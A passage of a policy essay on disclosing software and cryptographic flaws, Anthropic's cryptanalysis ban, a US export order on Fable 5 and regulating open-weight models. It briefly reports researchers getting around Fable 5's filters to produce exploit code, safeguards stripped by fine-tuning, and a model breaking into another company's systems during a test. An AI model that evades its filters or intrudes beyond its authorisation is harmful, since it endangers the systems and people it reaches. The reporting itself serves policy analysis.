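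The emergency measures in the PHP case would not suit everyone either. A museum can take its website down for two days with little disruption, but a hospital that turned off its scheduling system might have to cancel appointments. Arghire reports that many servers also run outdated versions of PHP. Their operators need more than notice of a fix for a current version. OpenAI has asked for ideas on repairing software that no longer gets security updates. It has also suggested that permanent, internet-wide scanning could one day be used to warn the owners of vulnerable sites or to patch their systems automatically. A mistake by a system that patches other people's computers could do a lot of damage.

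A rushed fix can break working software, or fail to close the flaw while showing attackers where it is. PHP's security team had good reason to worry about this in 2024, but its caution left a flaw open for two years. In 2026, two months of outside help produced a fix, which the team had been unable to agree on alone. The PHP Foundation's account suggests the team needed people and a decision more than extra time. A disclosure deadline can force a decision, but it does not provide people to test the fix.

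Private repair also has drawbacks for open-source projects. Madhavapeddy posted the web library's fix publicly because more reviewers might spot a mistake. A project that works in private loses most of those reviewers and has to decide whom to trust with early notice. Small distributors may be left out, and their users then get the fix later than everyone else's. Telling more distributors early would help those users, but would also make a leak more likely.

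Writing for Red Hat, a large distributor of open-source software, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Red Hat has an interest in this view, since large distributors are among the first to benefit from early warnings. Even so, PHP's maintainers could hardly have prepared so many organisations without an embargo. For a flaw in a little-used component, its maintainers may do better to skip the wide early warning, review the fix with a few people and release it within days.

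### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most hardware and software products on the EU market. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

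These duties begin with evidence of an attack, so a private report from a researcher does not trigger them. The Act sets no date for publishing technical details, and a manufacturer can comply under any of the three disclosure policies. If the scheduling company had learned on 1 May that an intruder had used Larkspur's flaw against a hospital, it would have had to warn the authorities by 2 May and send the fuller notification by 4 May. Its update came out on 8 June, so its final report would have been due by 22 June.

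Larkspur's volunteers would have no such duty if they did not develop the component commercially. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter obligations than manufacturers. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, but it would normally cover an ordinary scheduling program.

Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, three weeks before Project Zero moves to 30 days. Manufacturers will have to fix flaws without delay and provide security updates throughout a product's support period. Where practical, new products will have to install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. A clinic that buys its scheduling software after that date may no longer need staff to install the fix.

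## When should a discovery be withheld altogether?

Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how long a software flaw should stay secret, but all of them expect to publish the details eventually. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery without setting a date to publish its details. While testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and shows who sent them, and online banking, patient records and software updates all depend on it. The companies told the public how to guard against the weaknesses, but did not reveal which algorithms are weak or how an attack would work.

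### Who learned what, and when

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately in recent months. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not make clear whether both companies had found the same weaknesses.

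The US government made the first public announcement, on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies described discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but no "immediate and widespread threat". One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

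Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, as writing that the company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details.

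By then, some of the people best placed to find further weaknesses had stopped looking. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports, citing two unnamed people, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's pause followed in November.

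### A fix that takes years

The flaw in Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, is a mistake in one program that its maintainers can correct. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, even if the programmers implemented it correctly. The remedy is to replace the algorithm, which no single vendor can do for everyone. A browser and a website must both support a new algorithm before either can stop using the old one, and some devices have the old one built into their hardware.

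A disclosure deadline works by pushing a vendor to finish a fix. If Anthropic had started its new 30-day window for serious flaws on 5 December, the details would have come out on 4 January 2027, or on 5 March with a 90-day window. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of money and engineers, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems set up encryption keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything. The government may shorten these periods, but no plausible publication deadline would get the whole internet ready in 90 days.

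New algorithms also cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, hoping to read it later. If someone recorded a hospital's encrypted patient files in 2025, a working attack on that encryption would expose them no matter what the hospital installed afterwards. A software patch cannot retrieve stolen data either, but the thief had to break in before the patch arrived.

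Larkspur's fix showed attackers where the flaw was, but defenders can avoid that problem here. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, long before this discovery and for a different reason, so a bank that adopts them protects itself without revealing where the old algorithms are weak.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb.

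Bostrom also described attention hazards, which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which would work best. If defenders visibly worry about one of them, they help narrow the search. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can do the same, because people infer that a secret must be valuable.

The method that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding would be a data hazard. Their announcement carries some of the risk of an idea hazard, because every other laboratory can learn from it that an AI model can find such weaknesses. The government's guidance also created an attention hazard. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes how a respected cryptography engineer drew conclusions from what the government asked operators to replace, while other well-known figures shared their own hints.

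Almost any useful security warning is an information hazard, so the label doesn't settle whether to publish it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders if an effective defence exists, somebody has the resources to find it, and it can reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

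Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness too readily from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the vendor can usually write and distribute a patch. They warned that this might not hold for AI research, where some kinds of misuse have no patch. The discovery of December 2026 belongs to computer security, but it looks more like the cases that have no patch.

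### Four questions before publishing

Their argument and Bostrom's suggest four questions for anyone deciding whether to withhold a discovery. How likely is somebody else to find it? How soon might that happen? Can defenders act on the information? Would the announcement itself guide others to the discovery?

| Question | Larkspur's flaw | The weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Will somebody else find it? | Quite possibly, since many people can search the same code | Quite possibly, since two companies found weaknesses separately |
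| How soon? | Perhaps within weeks, and within days once the fix is public | Unknown, but sooner as other developers' models improve |
| Can defenders act on it? | Yes, once they have a fix or can switch off the faulty part | They can move to the new standards without the details, but this takes years |
| Does the announcement guide others? | Strongly, because it points to one small component | Less precisely, but it shows that a search can succeed |

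For Larkspur, the answers support reporting the flaw privately and then publishing it. The flaw would not stay secret for long, and the hospital needs to know which program to update. The announcement helps attackers, but the public code change would help them even without it.

For the cryptographic weaknesses, the answers support an unusual split in which the warning and the remedy are public but the method is reasonably withheld for now. Defenders need the warning and the remedy. Attackers would gain more than defenders from the method, because they could use it at once, before most systems had moved to the remedy. Keeping the whole discovery secret would have been worse, because organisations would have had no reason to hurry. Reuters reports that the announcement led Google and Mozilla to speed up their own moves.

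Deciding whether to name the affected algorithms is harder. Naming them would help a hospital with a small budget choose which systems to replace first, but it would also narrow an attacker's search.

The questions lead to a different answer for weaknesses that Anthropic found earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped develop in July. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers had no target, and publication let designers reconsider HAWK before anyone depended on it.

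On 30 November Anthropic published another result, a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report that the company first showed it to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers have judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Here too, publication could inform a choice many organisations had not yet made.

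### How long can a secret last?

Secrecy protects people only until an attacker makes the same discovery. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that a hostile group independently finds one of the weaknesses. The chance of this happening is then about 11 percent within six months and 62 percent within four years. If better open-weight models raised the monthly chance to 5 percent, those figures would be 26 and 91 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if they are close to these, secrecy would probably last long enough for the companies to move to new cryptography, but not for a slow government agency to do the same.

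Replacing algorithms faster would therefore do more good than guarding the secret more closely. The NCSC wants organisations to plan for this kind of change. Its *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. Cryptographic agility means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. An organisation that does this now will also be better prepared if someone finds a weakness in the new standards.

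Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced when they will reconsider the secrecy. They could at least list the events that would make them do so, as OpenAI's plan for critical software flaws does. The list could include independent rediscovery, because once hostile groups have the method, withholding it mainly keeps it from defenders.

### Anthropic's ban of 8 December

A company that keeps a discovery secret also has to consider whether its customers can make the same discovery. Three days after the joint statement, Anthropic changed its rules on cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, to prevent this. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibits customers from seeking Claude's help with new or better attacks on cryptography in common use, or with solving the hard mathematics that keeps it secure.

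New safeguards enforce the rule on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by blocking requests. They cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols. They apply to every customer, including the vetted researchers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than six in 100,000 Opus sessions.

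Customers may still add encryption to an app, replace outdated algorithms and look for bugs in cryptography code. Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity (the study of how difficult problems are to solve). Most people never ask Claude about these subjects, so the safeguards could block much of cryptographers' work and still affect only a low share of sessions.

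Anthropic does not explain why vetted researchers get no exception, but it is probably because vetting addresses a different danger. If a tester finds a flaw in a company's network and reports it, the company can repair it. But even a trustworthy cryptographer who breaks a widely used algorithm cannot fix all the systems that rely on it, and one careless message could leak the method.

### What if a downloaded model can do the same?

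Anyone with a sufficiently capable open-weight model could do the forbidden research in private. It is hard to predict when such a model will exist, because AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 did not cover cryptanalysis, and neither company had released the models that found the weaknesses. The usual lag of four to seven months is only a rough guide. If that lag applied to mathematics, and Anthropic released such a model in January 2027, an open-weight model would match it between May and August.

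At that point, anyone who could run the model and knew how to direct it could make the discovery, even if nobody had published anything about the method. Developers of open-weight models could not easily prevent this. Moonshot's filtering had little effect on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and removing the relevant mathematics would be even harder, since much of it is standard university material.

Until then, the ban makes it harder to get help with such work. OpenAI is also strengthening its safeguards against it, so people whom Claude turns away cannot count on getting help from OpenAI instead. The ban may also keep Claude's answers about code-breaking out of rivals' training data, which is a concern because Z.ai has tried to extract Fable 5's hacking abilities. But the ban can only give people more time to replace the old algorithms.

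An AI company that withholds a discovery must also protect the model that made it, because a thief who stole the weights could repeat the search without seeing the company's notes. If the company published the weights, others could do the same, and the discovery could not stay secret for long.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Cryptographers normally trust a result after others have tried to find mistakes in it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to check because anyone given the code can confirm that it recovers keys. A modest improvement like the AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement.

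Nobody outside a small circle can do either for the weaknesses announced in December. There is little reason to doubt that they exist, since two rival companies reported them and the British agency confirmed the discovery. But outsiders cannot judge their severity, which affects how much a hospital should spend and how fast. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

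The partial announcement also did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian fears that panic will drive organisations to replace their cryptography without the years of planning and testing that went into correcting old date formats before the year 2000, and that rush could take important systems offline. NIST might have calmed people, but Soghoian points out that its short statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries.

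The companies could let others check their claims without publishing the method. If a company had a complete attack, outsiders could set a test problem for it to solve, but this would reveal which algorithm is affected. A panel of independent cryptographers could instead study the findings in confidence and publish a judgement of their severity. Anthropic worked with outside reviewers before publishing its November result. Soghoian wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to talk about them, which would inform the public better but probably give away more.

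### A secret that is useful to its keepers

An unpublished method of breaking encryption is valuable to a government that collects other people's messages. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering whether to require that it see any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking first, and that people doing sensitive work hold security clearances. The agency, whose job includes exploiting such weaknesses, would then learn of them before the public could protect itself. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these particular weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

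OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees what and when, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast. Senator Ron Wyden disagreed. He argues in TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) that Americans will not be safer if AI companies halt cryptographic research or let the NSA control encryption, and that having many people look for flaws is a national strength.

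Altman is right that somebody has to coordinate a secret that affects several countries' defences, but it does not have to be an agency that also breaks codes. Soghoian would have NIST represent the government instead. NIST sets the civilian standards and has no comparable use for a weakness, though it would need enough expert staff to assess the findings.

### Research that defenders need

The ban on Claude covers the post-quantum standards that the agencies want everyone to move to. People trust an algorithm because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, as Anthropic and OpenAI themselves acknowledged in their joint statement. Green argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at public cryptanalysis, because the world was still choosing and adopting new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). At best, Green thought, researchers would come to trust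 the mathematical problems behind those algorithms.

Industry figures and independent experts have raised a similar objection to the NSA's ideas, saying that research controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite with approval, also argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

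These objections are stronger for the new algorithms than for the old ones. Defenders would learn little from another attack on an algorithm that everyone should already be replacing, but an attack on its replacement could save them from moving to something weak. Anthropic could therefore let a small group of vetted cryptographers use Claude to test the post-quantum standards if they agree to report serious weaknesses privately first. There is a good case for doing this soon, because every organisation that adopts the new standards makes a later discovery about them harder to publish.

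## What can governments still control once weights are public?

Six months before Anthropic chose to stop its customers from using Claude to break codes, the US government imposed a much broader restriction on the company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and no government can shut off the copies that people downloaded.

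### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. The directive covered access by foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending both models worldwide.

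Export control law normally governs what companies send abroad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two powers for its June order. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences for items that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The order was a private letter, of the kind Commerce regularly sends about chip exports to particular customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

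The law probably did not allow this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access was still pending in Congress. The government could argue that foreign companies can copy a model by training their own on its answers, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. The essay finds this argument weak because people can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing the code.

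Giving a foreigner the weights themselves would probably count as an export, but export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The rules therefore mainly restrict weights that a developer has not published, and have little effect on weights that anyone can download.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* lists the order as revoked.

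Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the Commerce Department's letter. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the department could send a similar letter to another company.

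### What the release of GLM-5.2 shows about the order

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Some reports therefore date the release earlier than CAISI (2026) does.

GLM-5.2 already existed before the order, although the timing of its release makes it look like a response. On 14 June, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026) that Z.ai had begun testing the model with some subscribers about two days earlier. The order may still have affected the launch date or the publicity. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, found the Saturday launch unusual and thought Z.ai was exploiting resentment of Anthropic's hidden safeguards against AI researchers, rather than of the order. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s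 AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the shutdown had made people doubt the reliability of American AI services.

The order may still have been useful despite the release. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, so nobody could get the full abilities of Mythos 5 by downloading GLM-5.2.

The reason for the order weakens the case for it, because the government took Fable 5 away from everyone over something people could already do with other models. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result,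 but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as far from cutting-edge.

Lawful users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and it came back with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless programming requests.

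### The developer before release

Governments have the most power over an open-weight model before its release, when one company still controls every copy. The EU, the US and China use that power very differently.

| | What it asks of developers | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Document their models; for the riskiest, also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Less paperwork, but no exemption for the riskiest models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
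| US | Offer the strongest models to the government for testing | American open-weight models exempt under the August framework | Voluntary |
| China | Obtain a licence to export any of 23 AI technologies | Technology already public is exempt; simpler licensing for open-source exports | Draft of October 2026 |

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, including those that foreign developers offer in the EU. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The accompanying code of practice lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess. The European Commission can have a developer withdraw a dangerous model, but the developer of an open-weight model could only stop distributing new copies.

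The threshold may miss efficient models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion weights at a time, so a developer could train a similar model on about 42 trillion tokens before exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who alter a model normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a few minutes of retraining therefore has no such duties.

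Strict rules can also lead developers to avoid a market. Meta, which had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, withheld the licence for its Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU. That kept lawful users there from using the models but would not have stopped a criminal from downloading them.

The US has long hesitated to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary testing before release. On 4 August the White House told companies that the testing would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *Open weight models excluded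 from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the testing framework.

The exemption was soon in doubt. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in the framework once they were as capable as the best closed ones. But a framework for American developers would still not cover Z.ai and Moonshot, which publish the open-weight models that are best at hacking.

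The US can try to slow such companies by denying them chips. It put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what other companies may supply to the company. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2, which it purportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

China's government has direct authority over these developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October. They would cover setting up restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American order, which restricted access to models that never left Anthropic's control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must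 register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that nobody can recall published weights. It also means a final rule would come too late to cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were public by early November. For future models, even simplified licensing could give officials a chance to object before publication. The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but it also wants most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Whether the rules delay the release of any dangerous model will depend on how officials apply them.

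### Hosting sites, inference providers and cloud companies

Governments can still regulate the companies that distribute or run a model once its weights are public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to act on notices of illegal content. American law broadly protects sites from liability for what users upload, except under federal criminal law. But a model is not illegal just because it can hack. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) calls for countries to outlaw programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, with an exception for authorised testing. That might cover a version of GLM-5.3 retrained and advertised for ransomware attacks, but it would not cover the original, which mostly helps people write software.

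Inference providers and cloud companies could do more, since they deal with users continuously. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The reporting requirement would not have covered customers who only ran a downloaded model, and the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The pending Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, which could include advanced chips. The law might therefore restrict a foreign customer who rents such chips to run GLM-5.3, even though the model is public.

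In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is a promising one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites an estimate that the US hosts 75 percent of the world's computing capacity.

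Export law is aimed at foreigners, however, so it doesn't cover an American criminal who rents machines in the United States. It also doesn't cover anyone who owns the hardware or rents it from a company outside American jurisdiction. Identity checks would also burden every lawful customer, and a foreign hospital might wait weeks for permission to run a model that its attackers already use.

### Business users

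American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and good enough. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen and that the programming tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

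Officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described a possible combination of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. By November, the administration had not restricted the models, but it was discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

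Congress is considering stronger measures for companies that sell to the government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which had become law as of mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them.

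Such rules may protect agencies from hidden faults in a model, but they do little about hacking, because attackers do not sell software to the government and would not disclose that they use Qwen. Companies that obey the rules may have to rebuild products that run safely on their own machines. Disclosure would cost them less, but a label that names only the country of origin would not show customers how the company runs the model or protects their data.

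### The person who commits the crime

Criminal law still applies however someone obtained the model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers, whatever tools the intruder uses. Someone who used GLM-5.3 to break into the computers of the hospital that runs Larkspur, the imaginary calendar component, would commit the same crime as someone who did it without AI.

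Attackers are harder to catch without a model provider's records, though they still leave traces on victims' machines and have to collect any ransom somehow. Many also live in countries that will not extradite them, and some work for governments. Both problems existed before open-weight models, but they matter more if cheap models let more people attack from places that police cannot reach.

Criminal law burdens lawful users the least of all these controls, provided that prosecutors leave honest researchers alone. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. A law against possessing a capable model would burden lawful users much more, because the volunteers who maintain Larkspur need the same abilities as an attacker to test their fixes.

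### Should American platforms exclude unsafe open models?

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety review. MacCarthy argues that developers should not escape testing by publishing a model's weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy writes that it would make no sense to test the successor less thoroughly just because its weights would be public.

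To enforce a review, MacCarthy proposes barring sites such as Hugging Face from distributing models that fail it, and American cloud companies from running them. Determined criminals might still find copies, but the models would be as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web.

Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. But reviewers can also test what the model does after retraining, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. His answer is weak because the provider of a closed model can monitor the fine-tuning and ban the customer.

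Copies abroad are a more serious problem. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, when a ban could no longer have removed the existing copies. To keep untested models from spreading, platforms would have to refuse every powerful new model until reviewers had tested it, and foreign sites could still offer it in the meantime.

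MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which helps even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works for attackers who depend on convenience. A lone criminal who cannot afford a machine for GLM-5.3 would have to find a foreign provider or rent hardware and hide what it was running. But a foreign intelligence service needs only one copy, which, unlike a gun, it can duplicate at almost no cost.

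Defenders would also lose tools. Hugging Face's responders and Madhavapeddy both turned to Chinese open-weight models when closed ones would not help. Many people outside security would be affected too, since the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. The government could exempt approved defenders, but small organisations would again have to apply for tools that attackers could download freely.

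A ban could also make misuse harder to see. The ransomware affiliates with the exposed server used OpenRouter, an American company that could in principle have noticed them. If American providers had to drop a model, its users would move to foreign providers or private machines, where American investigators would have little chance of getting records. This objection is weaker if American providers do little monitoring. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, no provider intervened while GLM-5.3 built working exploits.

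A narrower rule would therefore probably do more good than a ban. The US could require inference providers to check their customers and keep records when they serve models that test above a set level of hacking ability. This would hinder many of the convenience-seeking attackers that a ban would, but defenders could still download the weights. It would still burden confidential work, and attackers could avoid it by using providers abroad.

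Hedlin opposes banning open-weight models altogether because that would leave the rest of the world to rely on Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the US to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who publish models that meet set standards for performance and safety. The money could give companies a reason to test before release. But users can retrain a model after release, so one that met the standards when it was published could become dangerous soon afterwards.

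### Could the US and China agree?

A rule in one country doesn't stop developers in another from publishing model weights. MacCarthy therefore favours cooperation between the United States and China on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, and notes that they already work together against online scam centres. Both countries have reason to worry about a model that helps criminals anywhere attack hospitals and banks. As of August, when MacCarthy wrote, they planned to begin talks on AI safety in September.

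The two writers disagree about how the US should gain influence. MacCarthy would make safety reviews a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed. Hedlin thinks the US first needs strong open-weight models of its own. Otherwise, an American proposal to limit such models would hurt only Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could see it as a pretext for weakening a competitor. Current American policy gives some grounds for that suspicion, since officials have mixed safety concerns with accusations of copying and fears of losing customers.

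An agreement not to publish certain weights would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements because publication is visible. Each government could download and test the other country's published models without inspecting its laboratories. The two governments could agree on a set of cyber ranges and delay the release of any model that completed them, giving defenders a fixed period to prepare.

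Even a short delay could help. If an agreement lengthened the lag from four months to seven, Larkspur's overworked volunteers could get three fixes to the hospital in time instead of one.

Such a deal would be hard to keep. Chinese companies have won users by giving their weights away, and they would want something in return for waiting. The two governments would also have to share difficult tests without teaching developers how to score just below the limit. A company in a third country could publish a comparable model, or a thief could leak one. And an agreement on publication would not stop either government from using its unpublished models to hack the other.
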